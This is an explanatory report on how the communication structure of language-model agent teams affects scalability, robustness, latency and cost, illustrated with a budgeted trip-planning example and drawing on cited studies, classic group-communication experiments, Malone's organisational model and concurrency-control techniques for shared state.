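# How communication structure affects teams of language-model agents: scalability, robustness and latency

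## What is the communication structure of an agent team, and what is being traded off?

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, chooses an action such as searching the web or editing a file, and receives the result. This repeats until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. When several agents share a task, their designer has to decide which agents can send messages to which. This pattern is the team's communication structure, or topology. It affects how often the team succeeds, how long the user waits, how far one agent's mistake spreads and how much the work costs. A structure that improves one of these often makes another worse.

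### Why use more than one agent

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an agent's continuity comes from its context, the text the model can currently see. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) writes this as an update rule in which the software appends each action and its result to the agent's history, then truncates the history once it passes a maximum length. Developers count that length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Anthropic had to design around such a limit in the research assistant it described in June 2025. According to its account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the lead agent saved its plan to a separate memory at the start because anything beyond 200,000 tokens would be cut from its context.

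Long contexts may cause problems well before that point. In *HiMAP-Travel*, Bui, Li and Liu (2026) built a trip planner to address a problem they call constraint drift. As search results and intermediate reasoning pile up between the user's budget and the current decision, they suggest, the model gives the budget less and less attention. In their planner, a separate agent plans each day, so each context holds only that day's search results and reasoning. With the same model, training and tools, it produced fully valid itineraries 8.67 percentage points more often than a planner that worked through the days in order. It also had a shared monitor that blocked overspending, so the gain can't be attributed to shorter contexts alone.

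Dividing the work can also save time, because agents can plan separate days at the same time. It also lets one agent check another's draft, which may catch errors.

But teams also face what Kim and colleagues call a coordination tax. A single agent has the whole history in one place, while team members have to compress their findings into messages, which loses some of the information. Messages can also do harm. In the account that Willison quotes, Anthropic's early research agents launched 50 subagents for simple queries and distracted each other with constant updates.

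### The structures, shown on a four-day trip

A topology is a graph, with agents as points and channels as lines. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a team on such a graph as working in rounds. In each round, an agent receives messages from the agents with lines leading to it, adds them to its prompt and produces a new response. Lines can have a direction. In *Topology Matters* (2025), a line from one agent to another means that the second sees the first one's output. Most teams in the literature use two-way channels.

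Suppose a user wants a four-day trip, with transport, beds, meals and sights, for at most 500 dollars.

A *single agent* books the train, finds a bed for the first night and continues through day four, keeping a running total in its context, so there is nothing to reconcile. But no other agent checks the total, and the user has to wait while the agent plans the four days one after another.

In an *independent* structure, four agents each plan one day of a trip without any contact, and a small program joins the results. If the agents see only the full budget of 500 dollars, each might reasonably spend 160 on its day, and the merged trip would cost 640. A fixed limit of 125 dollars a day keeps the trip within budget, but the agent for day one can't make a plan if the train alone costs 140, even if day three needs only 60. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the aggregator concatenates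 the outputs without comparing them, so any gain must come from parallel work alone.

A *centralised* structure adds a coordinator, an agent that divides the work, collects the results and decides when to stop. The coordinator might allot 200 dollars to day one, because of the train, and 100 to each of the other days. When the planner for day two reports that the cheapest bed leaves it 30 dollars short, the coordinator takes 30 from day three and asks for a new plan. The workers never message one another. Every report enters the coordinator's context, so the coordinator is well placed to catch errors, but work can queue while it waits for the coordinator.

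A *hierarchical* structure has coordinators in two or more layers. One agent at the top could give 300 dollars to a coordinator for days one and two, and 200 to another for days three and four. Each coordinator would have two day planners below it, so no coordinator has to read more than two reports. But to move 30 dollars from day four to day one, a request has to go up through the top agent and an instruction has to come back down. The extra layer is hardly worth having for such a short trip. It makes more sense when a team is too large for one coordinator's context.

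In a *peer-to-peer* structure, the day planners exchange messages directly and none has authority over the others. For example, the planner for day one announces the price of the train, and the others offer cuts. Kim and colleagues connect every pair of agents and let them debate over several rounds towards a consensus. A chain, in which each planner exchanges messages only with the planners for the days before and after, is also peer-to-peer. If two planners both claim the last 40 dollars, the graph doesn't determine whose claim holds, so the designer needs a further rule about whose version of the budget counts.

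A *hybrid* structure keeps the coordinator and adds some direct channels between workers. If days two and three of a trip are in the same city, for example, the planners for those days can agree on one hotel directly while the coordinator manages the budget.

Papers name these arrangements differently, and "hierarchical" causes the most confusion. Bui and colleagues use it for one coordinator directly above several day planners, which is a star. Kim and colleagues call that graph centralised but label its coordination policy "hierarchical". Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field, classify systems with several layers as "hybrid". "Decentralised" is also ambiguous. The prompts in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) place two agents in a "decentralized travel-planning team" but forbid them to communicate.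 This report uses the terms as defined in the table, whatever label a source uses.

| Structure | The trip team | Channels between agents | Other labels in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 agent | 0 | |
| Independent | 4 planners | 0 | "decentralized" (*Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*) |
| Centralised | 1 coordinator, 4 planners | 4 | "hierarchical" (Bui and colleagues) |
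| Hierarchical | 3 coordinators, 4 planners | 6 | "hybrid" (Qi and colleagues) |
| Peer-to-peer | 4 planners | 3 in a chain, 6 if every pair connects | "decentralized" (Kim and colleagues), "distributed" (Qi and colleagues) |
| Hybrid | 1 coordinator, 4 planners | 5 or more | |

### Scalability, robustness, latency and their price

Scalability is how success, speed and cost change as a team grows. Experimenters measure it by running the same tasks with, say, one, two, four and eight agents and recording the success rate at each size. The result depends heavily on the task. Four agents can each plan one day of the trip, but eight would have to split each day into morning and afternoon and agree on who plans lunch.

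Robustness is how well the team's result survives errors, faults or hostile behaviour by some of its agents. Researchers usually test it by planting a fault, such as a false hotel price in one agent's context, and comparing accuracy with and without it. Accuracy with the fault matters as well as the size of the drop, because a team that falls from 80 to 60 percent loses more than one that falls from 50 to 45 but still produces better trips. Kim and colleagues also report a related figure, the team's error rate divided by that of a single agent. This ratio counts ordinary failures with no planted fault, so it can exceed one simply because the task was poorly suited to being divided.

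Latency is the wall-clock time from receiving a task to delivering the result. It depends partly on the graph, since some steps have to wait for others, but also on factors outside the graph. Bui and colleagues report that planning the days of a trip in parallel cut latency by a factor of 2.5, but their system runs at most three day planners at once. A four-day trip therefore takes two batches, and the fourth planner waits although no channel in the graph requires it to. Latency also depends on the difficulty of the request. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), which describes a team under a central supervisor, reports 30 to 300 seconds depending on the complexity of the itinerary. Because latency can vary tenfold within one system, comparing structures means little unless they receive the same requests.

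All three figures need the token cost beside them. A designer can buy a higher success rate with extra attempts, robustness with a second agent on the same day's plan, and speed with many agents running at once. If a team beats a single agent while spending four times as much, the money may explain the result better than the structure does. Kim and colleagues express the extra work as coordination overhead:

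overhead = (turns used by the team − turns used by one agent) ÷ turns used by one agent × 100%

Independent teams took 58% more turns than a single agent, peer-to-peer teams 263% more, centralised teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. A job that takes a single agent ten turns would therefore take a centralised team between 38 and 39. Turns are only a rough measure of token use, since one turn may be far longer than another. The experiment gave single agents and teams the same limit on total iterations, so an equal limit does not guarantee equal use.

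### What else changes when the structure changes

Topology is one part of a team's design. Qi and colleagues separate it from the agents' roles, the form of their messages and the way the work unfolds at run time. In practice, changing one of these tends to change the others. Adding a coordinator to four independent planners changes the graph, but it also adds a role with a new prompt, another agent's tokens and a new rule for combining results. Two teams with the same star-shaped graph can differ in everything that Kim and colleagues say the coordinator's policy must specify: how to merge the workers' outputs, whether the coordinator may override them, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when to stop.

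The rule for combining agents' outputs can matter as much as the channels between them. If four agents each draft the whole trip in isolation, a program that pastes the drafts together produces nonsense, while one that picks the cheapest valid draft may do rather well, even though the communication graph is the same. The independent teams in Kim and colleagues' study had no vote or selection step, so their scores are little evidence of how well majority voting works.

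Prompt wording is another confounder. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, had language-model agents act as participants in 30 classic social-science experiments and scored how often they reproduced the direction of the human result, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score with GLM-5.3 was 0.453, but paraphrasing the shared role instruction, with everything else fixed, moved it as low as 0.220 and as high as 0.593. Simulated experiments differ from tasks such as trip planning or programming, but a study that rewrites its prompts for each topology could likewise mistake an effect of wording for an effect of topology.

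This is a reason to be careful about headline differences. Yang and colleagues report that performance varies by up to 10% between topologies on exam questions, school mathematics and short programming exercises, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. One of their four "topologies" is debate, which describes how agents interact at least as much as which agents can communicate. A model can also answer these tests without acting on any environment, and Kim and colleagues argue that team results on such tests can be a misleading guide to longer tasks that use tools. They hold tools, task prompts and the computing budget constant across structures and repeat the comparison on nine models from three companies, which makes the effect of structure much easier to see.

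### Where the question comes from

Psychologists studied communication structure in human groups long before language models. Alex Bavelas, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a mathematical description of group structures in the late 1940s, and his doctoral student Harold Leavitt tested whether it applied to real groups. For *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (1949), Leavitt divided 100 undergraduates into twenty groups of five. Each member held a card with five symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol common to all the cards by passing written notes through slots in a partitioned table. Leavitt blocked some of the slots to create four structures, with five groups in each: a circle, a chain, a Y and a wheel (a star with one person at the centre). He gave every group fifteen problems.

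The wheel groups soon settled into sending everything to the centre and waiting for the answer. At their best they needed 8 notes, the theoretical minimum, while the circle groups averaged 19.6. Times varied so widely that Leavitt doubted the experiment had really tested speed, and the wheel was significantly faster than the circle only on each group's fastest correct trial (32 seconds against 50). Circle groups made more errors, with a median of 14 against 4, but they corrected 61 percent of them, and their members enjoyed the work more than most people in the wheel did. One wheel group did badly in its early trials because the man at the centre mistook incoming information for answers and passed it on as answers.

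From the late 1970s, researchers in distributed artificial intelligence asked similar questions about computer programs. In the contract net protocol, one program announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer awards the job. In a blackboard system, programs post partial results to a common store. Kim and colleagues point out that classical mechanisms such as the blackboard assume fixed message formats, which limits their direct use with agents that write ordinary prose.

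Leavitt's findings also can't be assumed to hold for agent teams. In one of their 30 experiments, Zheng and colleagues compared a star with a ring, using eight agents over eight rounds, and ran the comparison five times on each of eight models. The star did better in 3 of the 40 runs, the ring did better in 4, and they tied in the other 33. The ties suggest that the task was too easy or too hard, or the scoring too coarse, to separate the two structures.

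## How does a decision travel through each structure?

The members of Leavitt's wheel groups settled among themselves that the person at the centre would work out the answer. In a team of agents, the designer usually sets the routine in advance, using prompts and code that determine who can make proposals, who sees them, who can overrule them and who ends the discussion.

Suppose the planner for day two of the four-day trip finds a cheap guesthouse in the mountains and proposes that the traveller sleep there rather than in the city. Day three would then have to start in the mountains, so the choice also affects that day's planner.

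### From proposal to commitment

In an independent team, the planner for day two writes the guesthouse into its plan. No other agent sees the proposal, so none can object, and each planner stops when it has finished its own day. The planner for day three assumes a start in the city. A program then joins the two plans unchanged, so the itinerary has the traveller spending the night in the mountains and starting the next day in the city. Kim and colleagues count misread messages, conflicting assignments and agents working from different versions of the task's state as coordination failures. They put the rate for independent teams at zero, because these teams don't coordinate. The clash over the guesthouse would therefore show up only as some other type of error, or in the final score.

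In a centralised team, the coordinator has the reports on both day two and day three, so it can notice that the guesthouse chosen for day two doesn't fit the plan for day three. It may reject the guesthouse, or accept it and send day three back with a new starting point. The planner for day three has no part in this decision and receives only what the coordinator passes on. The coordinator also decides when the plan is good enough, although Kim and colleagues allow it five rounds at most. They report a coordination failure rate of 1.8% for this structure.

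A lot depends on how well the coordinator divides the work. Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026), in *COOP²*, studied this in a game where agents gather simple resources to make the tools they need to collect better ones. Leaders running on the small model GPT-5.4-mini sometimes sent workers to collect things they had no tool for, and the workers followed these instructions. In teams of three, the average shortfall in prerequisites was 0.57 with a leader and 0.23 when the agents worked alone. With the stronger GPT-5.4, it was lower with a leader (0.11) than when the agents worked alone (0.24). Each figure is an average of only five runs.

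Yang, Nourzad and colleagues conclude that a centralised team needs a capable coordinator, but they changed the coordinator's model and the workers' model together. Kim and colleagues varied the two separately on a web research task. In all three model families, teams did slightly better when the workers had the stronger model. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 workers under a Claude Sonnet 3.7 coordinator answered 42% of questions correctly, compared with 37% when the models were swapped. The gaps are small enough that chance may explain them. Dividing up a web search may also be easier than planning a game with a strict order of steps.

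With two layers of coordinators, the guesthouse proposal goes first to the manager for days one and two. That manager can check the price but can't see day three, so it passes the question up. The top coordinator asks the manager for days three and four, who asks the planner for day three. The proposal crosses four channels to reach the agent it affects, and both managers and the top coordinator restate it. A designer can shorten the route by letting managers settle small matters alone, but then has to define which matters are small. Kim and colleagues did not test a team with several layers, so their results can't show how accurately a proposal would reach the last agent.

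In a peer-to-peer team, the planner tells all the others about the guesthouse and they debate it. Kim and colleagues use three agents, who debate for a fixed three rounds and then decide by majority vote. Three voters can't tie on a yes-or-no question, but four trip planners could, so they would need a tie-break. A simple vote also gives the planner for day one, who is barely affected, as much say as the planner for day three. Debating teams had a coordination failure rate of 3.2%.

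The order of speaking can matter. Yang, Nourzad and colleagues also tested a chain, in which agents discussed their plans one after another before acting. Later speakers tended to follow earlier ones, which made the plans more consistent but made the agents less likely to switch to a more valuable resource. The first speaker thus had some of the influence of a coordinator but lacked the overview. The game also did not advance until the last agent had spoken. Three GPT-5.4 agents completed about 54 steps before the episode ended, compared with 100 when they worked alone.

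In a hybrid team, the planners for days two and three can agree on the guesthouse directly and tell the coordinator afterwards. This is quick, but decisions travel by two routes. If the coordinator has meanwhile cut day three's budget, assuming the day would start in the city, its instruction conflicts with the planners' agreement. The coordinator keeps overall control in Kim and colleagues' design, but it can only resolve conflicts it detects. Hybrid teams had by far the highest coordination failure rate, 12.4%, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the protocol's complexity.

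### What the steps cost

Computer scientists often compare algorithms by how the number of basic operations grows with the size of the problem. Meyerson and Qiu (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers need to analyze agent systems this way, with language-model operations as the basic unit. Kim and colleagues provide a simple version of this analysis. Let *n* be the number of agents (not counting a coordinator), *k* the maximum number of steps an agent takes in a round, *r* the number of coordinator rounds, *d* the number of debate rounds and *p* the number of extra peer rounds in a hybrid. The formulas show growth without constant factors.

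| Structure | Model calls | Sequential depth | Messages | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | k | k | 0 | k |
| Independent | nk + 1 | k | 1 | nk |
| Centralised | rnk + r | r | rn | rnk |
| Peer-to-peer | dnk + 1 | d | dn | dnk |
| Hybrid | rnk + r + p | r, plus any peer rounds that hold up the coordinator | rn, plus peer requests | (r + p)nk |

The centralised formula for calls counts up to *k* steps by each of *n* workers in each of *r* rounds, plus one call per round by the coordinator. Memory is the total history that the agents store, so it grows in the same way. For the hybrid, the paper also gives a second, larger estimate of the calls, (*r* + *p*)*nk*, which counts each peer round as a full set of steps by every agent instead of a single call.

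Sequential depth is the number of stages that must happen one after another. The formulas give a single agent's depth in steps, but *r* and *d* count rounds of up to *k* steps each. Kim and colleagues allowed a single agent 10 steps. Their centralised teams had three workers, each taking three steps per round, over at most five rounds. Such a team can make up to 45 worker calls and 5 coordinator calls, and its longest sequence is 20 calls (three worker steps and one coordinator call in each of five rounds). A debate among three agents, with three rounds of three steps, takes up to 27 calls and a final vote, but its longest sequence is only 10. These ceilings are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that single agents and teams had the same limit on total iterations. The formulas are therefore a better guide to how resource use grows than to how much this experiment used.

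Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns and debating teams 26.1. If a turn corresponds to a call, the centralised teams used a little over half of their limit and the debating teams used almost all of theirs. That would make sense if a coordinator can stop once it has a good enough answer, while a debate has a fixed length.

The formula for peer-to-peer teams gives only *dn* messages because it counts broadcasts. Each agent posts one message per round, however many others receive it. If every pair of agents has a channel, there are n(n − 1)/2 channels, which grows roughly with the square of *n*. Three agents have three channels and post three messages a round, so the two counts are the same at the size Kim and colleagues mostly tested. With 100 agents, there are 4,950 channels but only 100 broadcasts a round. The other 99 agents have to read each broadcast, and users of language models pay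 for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, so the count of broadcasts leaves out most of the cost.

### A team of 100 workers

If 100 workers each send a single coordinator a 1,000-token report every round, the coordinator reads 100,000 tokens per round. Unless it discarded or summarised something, the 200,000-token context limit that Anthropic designed around in 2025 would be reached after two rounds, even without counting the coordinator's own instructions.

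With ten managers between the workers and the top coordinator, each manager reads ten reports, totaling 10,000 tokens, and writes a 1,000-token summary. The top coordinator reads the ten summaries, also 10,000 tokens. No agent reads more than a tenth of what the single coordinator read. The team as a whole reads slightly more, 110,000 tokens, because it reads the summaries as well as the reports. The decision also waits for an extra layer, and the top coordinator receives an average of 100 tokens about each worker instead of 1,000. If the worker's report and the manager's summary each preserve a crucial detail 90% of the time, the detail reaches the top coordinator only 81% of the time.

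In a full mesh, where every pair of workers has a channel, each worker reads the other 99 workers' reports. That is 99,000 tokens per worker and 9.9 million for the team, about 99 times as much as with a single coordinator. Each worker reads almost as much as the coordinator in the star and still has its own work to do. In a chain, each worker reads at most two reports, but news takes 99 hops to travel from one end to the other.

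| Structure | Channels | Most read by one agent per round | Read by the whole team per round | Hops between the two most distant agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 100 | 100,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 2 |
| Ten managers and a top coordinator | 110 | 10,000 | 110,000 | 4 |
| Chain | 99 | 2,000 | 198,000 | 99 |
| Full mesh | 4,950 | 99,000 | 9,900,000 | 1 |

The figures cover only reports, so instructions from coordinators would add to the first two rows. A designer can also change the figures while keeping the same graph, for instance by asking for 200-token reports or by having workers report only when something has changed. But shorter reports bring back the problem of lost detail.

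### Malone's model of firms and markets

Economists and management researchers studied a similar trade-off long before language-model agents existed. *Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets* (Malone, 1987) compares two kinds of hierarchy and two kinds of market by three costs. Production cost covers the capacity needed to do the work and the delay before it is done. Coordination cost covers the communication links and messages needed to assign tasks. Vulnerability cost is the expected loss when a worker or manager fails.

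The derivations appear in an earlier working paper, *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure and Its Use in Predicting Effects* (1986), which uses a car maker as its running example. Suppose the company has five product lines and five engineering teams. The table shows what happens when one line needs a car designed.

| Structure | Who assigns the task | Links | Messages per task | Production cost | Vulnerability cost |
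|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product hierarchy | The line's manager gives it to the line's own engineers | 5 | 2 | High | Above a decentralised market |
| Functional hierarchy | The executive office passes it to a head of engineering, who picks a team | 6 | 4 | Low | Above a centralised market |
| Centralised market | A broker picks one of five contractors | 10 | 4 | Low | Above a decentralised market |
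| Decentralised market | The line's manager asks all five contractors for bids | 25 | 12 | Low | Lowest |

The 12 messages in the decentralised market are five requests, five bids, one award and one notice of completion. Production cost is high in the product hierarchy because one product line's engineers may sit idle while another's are overloaded. In the other three structures, the product lines share the engineers, so whoever is free can take the next task.

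The ranking by vulnerability follows from what happens after a failure. If a contractor fails in a market, another takes over and the company loses only some time. If a product line's engineers fail in a product hierarchy, that line stops because it has no other engineers. If the broker or the head of engineering fails, all five lines stop. Whether a product hierarchy is more vulnerable than a functional one depends on how often engineers fail compared with managers, so the model doesn't rank the two. A reply in the same journal, *Note—Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets*, proposed broadening the definition of vulnerability to include the opportunities a company misses when its structure keeps it from adjusting to a change.

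The four structures have fairly close parallels in agent teams. The functional hierarchy is a tree, the broker resembles a coordinator, and the decentralised market works like the contract net protocol. None of the four is a debate, because in each a single manager or broker makes the assignment. Malone also considers an organisation where one manager takes every decision. Its coordination cost is as low as the product hierarchy's and its production cost is as low as a market's, but it seems rare among large human organisations. Malone suggests that the number of decisions soon exceeds what one manager and their staff can handle, and that computers might raise this limit. The size of a coordinator agent's context sets a similar limit.

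### Where the assumptions fail for language models

In Malone's model, a manager receives an exact description of each task and knows which workers are free and which of them is best suited to it. Agents mostly exchange ordinary prose, which can be incomplete or ambiguous. For example, a worker told to "sleep near the station" has to guess whether that is a requirement or a suggestion. The leaders in the game who sent workers out without the right tools also lacked knowledge that Malone's managers have by definition. Each extra message between agents is another chance for misunderstanding, a risk that Malone's model omits because it includes only the cost of sending the message.

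The model also assumes that workers fail independently. Suppose three agents each get a question wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only 10.4% of cases. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single agent. Agents running on the same model, with similar prompts and sources, probably fall somewhere between these cases. Kim and colleagues note that the agents in a team share a base model and that isolated agents duplicate errors, but they don't measure how strongly the errors correlate. Without that figure, it's hard to say how much protection a second or third agent adds.

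Perhaps the most important difference between Malone's model and a team of language-model agents is what counts as a failure. In Malone's model, a failed worker stops working properly, the manager finds out, and another worker takes the task if one is available. A failed agent often delivers work that looks finished. Nobody reassigns a task that appears to be done, so the spare capacity that makes a market robust may go unused. As Qi and colleagues point out, an invented fact or a misrouted message can also spread through later rounds and make the original error hard to trace. Checking is therefore more valuable for agent teams than in Malone's model, and the case for structures that rely on replacing failed workers is weaker.

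Finally, tasks in the model are linked only when one follows another for the same product or when they compete for the same workers. The mountain guesthouse example involves a different kind of link, because a choice on one day changes what would be a good plan for another. Such links are common in trip planning and programming. Malone's ranking of structures by coordination cost covers the effort of assigning work, but not the effort of making the results fit together.

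### What the theory predicts

A star should scale well until the workers' reports fill the coordinator's context, after which adding workers should help little or even do harm. A tree should scale further if its summaries keep the details that matter. On a fixed token budget, a full mesh should reach its limit at a smaller size than either, because reading messages leaves agents fewer tokens for work. Independent teams have no such limit, but they can use extra agents only if the task splits into parts that don't affect one another.

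How much agents need to communicate also depends on the problem. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues analyse three types of problem mathematically in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*. Looking up a fact in a long text requires almost no communication, since each agent can search its own part. Tracking a changing state, such as the position of a ball under shuffled cups, can go faster when agents split the sequence of moves, because each can work out the net effect of its own share. Questions that take a chain of lookups, each depending on the last answer, require a lot of communication if the facts are spread across agents. An experiment that uses only one of these types could therefore make a structure look much better or worse than it would on the others.

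For robustness, a coordinator that checks reports should stop many of its workers' errors, but its own errors reach the whole team. In a tree, a manager's mistake should mainly affect the branch below it, unless the manager includes it in the summary it sends up. Debate should help most when the agents make different mistakes, and may reinforce an error they share. Agents in an independent team can't mislead one another, but their mistakes go into the final result unchecked.

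An independent team should have the lowest latency, since it needs only one round. In every round, a centralised team has to wait for its slowest worker (the straggler) and then for the coordinator to read and respond. A tree adds a wait at each layer. In a debate, which has no coordinator, every agent needs the others' messages before it can start the next round, and adding agents gives each one more to read. In all of these structures, the part of the job that agents can't do in parallel limits the speed-up (Amdahl's law).

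## Who decides what is true about the shared task?

A coordinator that has to approve every booking can still approve one the traveller can't afford if its budget figure is out of date. The structures described so far determine who may make a decision, but not where the team keeps the budget, the dates and the list of bookings, or which version counts when two agents have different ones. These shared facts are the team's world state, and authority over them is a separate design choice.

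The distinction is easy to see in teams that write software, because their world state is a set of files. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built STORM, in which a manager assigns work to several engineer agents who edit one shared set of files. They compared it with teams that also had a manager but gave each engineer a private copy of the files and merged the copies at the end. *Claim Plane* (2026) describes CAID, which also combines a central manager with isolated workspaces. Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, had two agents work on one shared set of files without a coordinator. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, also tested pairs without a coordinator, but gave each agent its own copy of the files. The two agents could communicate only by message until a program merged their work.

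| | One shared store | Separate copies, merged later |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinator assigns the work | STORM | CAID; the comparison teams of Liu and colleagues |
| Peers divide the work themselves | AgentRoom | The pairs tested by Khatua and colleagues |

Some systems combine features from more than one column. *BusMA* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which workers message one another directly and keep their reasoning and tool results in private memories. A communication channel, the bus, stores every message in one ordered history, which a chair agent reads to find disagreements and missing evidence. The record is central, but it contains only what the workers have sent.

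### Five places to keep the budget

When a team keeps its shared state in the message history, the conversation is its only record of the budget. Each agent updates the state by sending a message and works out the current balance from the messages it has received. Nobody decides between conflicting messages unless the designer adds a rule, such as "the latest message counts". An agent's figure becomes outdated when a message arrives late or two messages cross. BusMA numbers its messages to show which came first, but a worker may already have acted on the earlier one. According to *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026), frameworks without a shared environment must reconstruct common facts from messages in this way.

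The shared facts can be kept in the coordinator's context. Workers report what they have spent, and the coordinator keeps the total and tells each worker what it needs to know. Only the coordinator can change the record, and it settles any disagreements. The coordinator's total is out of date whenever a worker has spent money since last reporting, and a worker's figure is out of date once the coordinator moves money without telling it. Having the facts in one place seems to help. *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of agents that act in simulated physical environments, found that messages generally helped decentralised teams but only partly made up for the loss of a central view.

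A team can keep the balance in a shared store, such as a file, database or blackboard. Any agent may read it, and the store's software settles conflicts by applying rules about who may write and when. What an agent has read may be out of date by the time it writes. The gap between reading and writing usually lasts milliseconds in a database, but a language-model agent may spend minutes reasoning before it writes.

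The environment can decide what is true by accepting or rejecting the agents' proposed actions, so the agents never write to the state themselves. For example, when the hotel agent proposes a booking for 300 dollars, the environment checks the balance, applies or refuses the booking, and shows the agents the result. An agent's view of the state can still become outdated while it reasons, but an outdated proposal does no harm as long as the environment's rules cover the case.

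In Concordia, a framework for social simulations, the environment is a "game master", a language model that interprets each action as part of a story. Orogat and colleagues wrote a minimal version in which ordinary code checks the actions. Concordia took a median of 30.6 seconds to answer "What is 2+2?", while the coded version took 0.52 seconds. Orogat and colleagues attribute the difference to Concordia's implementation, which also runs persistent loops and saves its state. An environment that checks actions therefore need not be slow. Code works well for enforcing a budget, because the rule is simple arithmetic. A language model could judge actions that the designer hadn't foreseen, but might get the arithmetic wrong.

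*In copies that peers reconcile.* Each agent edits its own copy, and the copies are merged by a rule fixed in advance, so no single agent arbitrates. Agents don't see each other's edits until the next exchange, which may come within a fraction of a second or only at the end of the job. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) uses conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), which guarantee that all copies are identical once they have received the same edits. To claim a piece of work, an agent writes its name beside it, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If two agents write their names at once, all copies keep the same name, and the other agent looks for different work.

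### What common frameworks provide

Orogat and colleagues classify agent frameworks by what controls the flow of work. In a graph-based framework such as LangGraph, the developer fixes the order of steps. In a role-based framework such as CrewAI, the agents delegate to one another while they work. In an environment-based framework such as Concordia, the environment mediates every step. They gave each type the same request, to plan a four-day trip from Boston to New York for 500 dollars, using the coded version in place of Concordia. Each used planner, flight, hotel and budget agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini.

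| What controls the flow | Framework | Model calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | LangGraph | 4 | 138 | 45 |
| The agents | CrewAI | 7 | 2,677 | 463 |
| The environment | Coded version | 4 | 296 | 204 |

In LangGraph, each agent ran once, and the program called the search tool and calculator directly. CrewAI attaches tools to agents, so each of the three specialists needed a second call to read its tool's result. Like LangGraph, the coded environment needed one call per agent, but it included the state of the trip in everything the agents read. The comparison covers the resources used for one short request, not the quality of the plans.

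Controlling the flow affects the budget only indirectly. If the developer runs the hotel agent after the flight agent and passes it the new balance, the two can't spend the same money. If the developer runs them in parallel to save time, both agents can spend the same money, and nothing in the graph prevents it.

The frameworks' built-in memory wouldn't reliably help either. In one part of a memory test, Orogat and colleagues gave agents facts, later changed some of them, and asked questions that depended on the new versions. The best configuration, LangGraph with a searchable store, averaged 20.2%, with 36.0% on questions that needed one updated fact and 4.5% on those that needed several. Replacing the small open model with Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered the average to 16.5%. Each configuration ran only once, so the scores could vary between runs, but the frameworks' design also limits them. All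 four in the memory test (CrewAI, LangGraph, Agno and OpenAI's SDK) only append to memory and have no built-in operation to revise or remove a fact. "500 dollars remain" therefore stays in memory beside "200 dollars remain", and a search may return either. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the balance in an ordinary database.

### Two agents spend the same money

Suppose the flight agent and the hotel agent both read that 500 dollars remain. Each searches for a minute, books something for 300 dollars and writes 200 as the new balance. The record now shows 200 dollars left, although the team has spent 600. Database researchers call this a lost update, because the second write erases the effect of the first. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance.

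With a *lock*, the flight agent reserves the budget record before reading it. The hotel agent waits a minute, reads 200 and looks for a cheaper room. No work is wasted, but the job takes two minutes, the same as with one agent. Databases often let several readers share a lock and require exclusive access only for writing. With a shared lock, both agents would read 500, and each would then wait for the other to release its lock before writing. The software has to cancel one agent's work to end this deadlock.

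With a *version check*, neither agent waits. Both agents read version 7 of the record. The flight agent writes first and creates version 8, so the store rejects the hotel agent's write, which still refers to version 7. The hotel agent reads the new balance and searches again. The job again takes about two minutes, and the team runs three searches instead of two.

With a *single writer*, only one agent or program may change the balance. Both agents ask it for 300 dollars. It approves the flight and tells the hotel agent that 200 dollars remain, so here too the hotel agent has to search again. The writer could avoid the second search by allotting money beforehand, but it would have to guess the prices. Requests may also queue when the team is large.

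With *later merging*, each agent finishes its search on its own copy after a minute. A program that merges text line by line accepts 200, because both copies made the same change from 500 to 200. If the record lists bookings instead of a balance, a merge that keeps both entries reveals the total of 600, but only once both agents have finished. One of them then has to start again. If both have already paid for non-refundable bookings, it is too late to undo the overspending.

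Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, tested several such rules on ten pairs of tasks, half of them office work and half repairs to a server cluster. They designed each pair so that the two agents would interfere with each other, and ran it ten times under each rule. A run counted as correct if it ended in a state that the agents could have reached by working one after the other.

| Rule | Speed compared with taking turns | Tokens compared with taking turns | Problems |
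|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | About the same | Only 13% of runs correct |
| Locks | 1.04 times | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Version check, then restart the task | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 restarts per run |
| Notify and repair | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | An agent misjudged a notice in 5 of 100 runs |

Locks did badly because agents read widely when they start, so each soon held a shared lock on something the other wanted to change. Broad reading also hurt the version check, since a change to anything an agent had read could force it to start over.

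Lyu and colleagues propose a rule called notify and repair. The software ranks the agents before they start. When a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has read, the software notifies the lower-ranked agent, which chooses what to redo. The hotel agent would receive notice mid-search that 200 dollars remain, drop the expensive rooms and keep its notes on neighbourhoods. If writes arrive in the wrong order, the software undoes and reapplies them. It holds back anything it can't undo, such as a payment, until all higher-ranked agents have finished.

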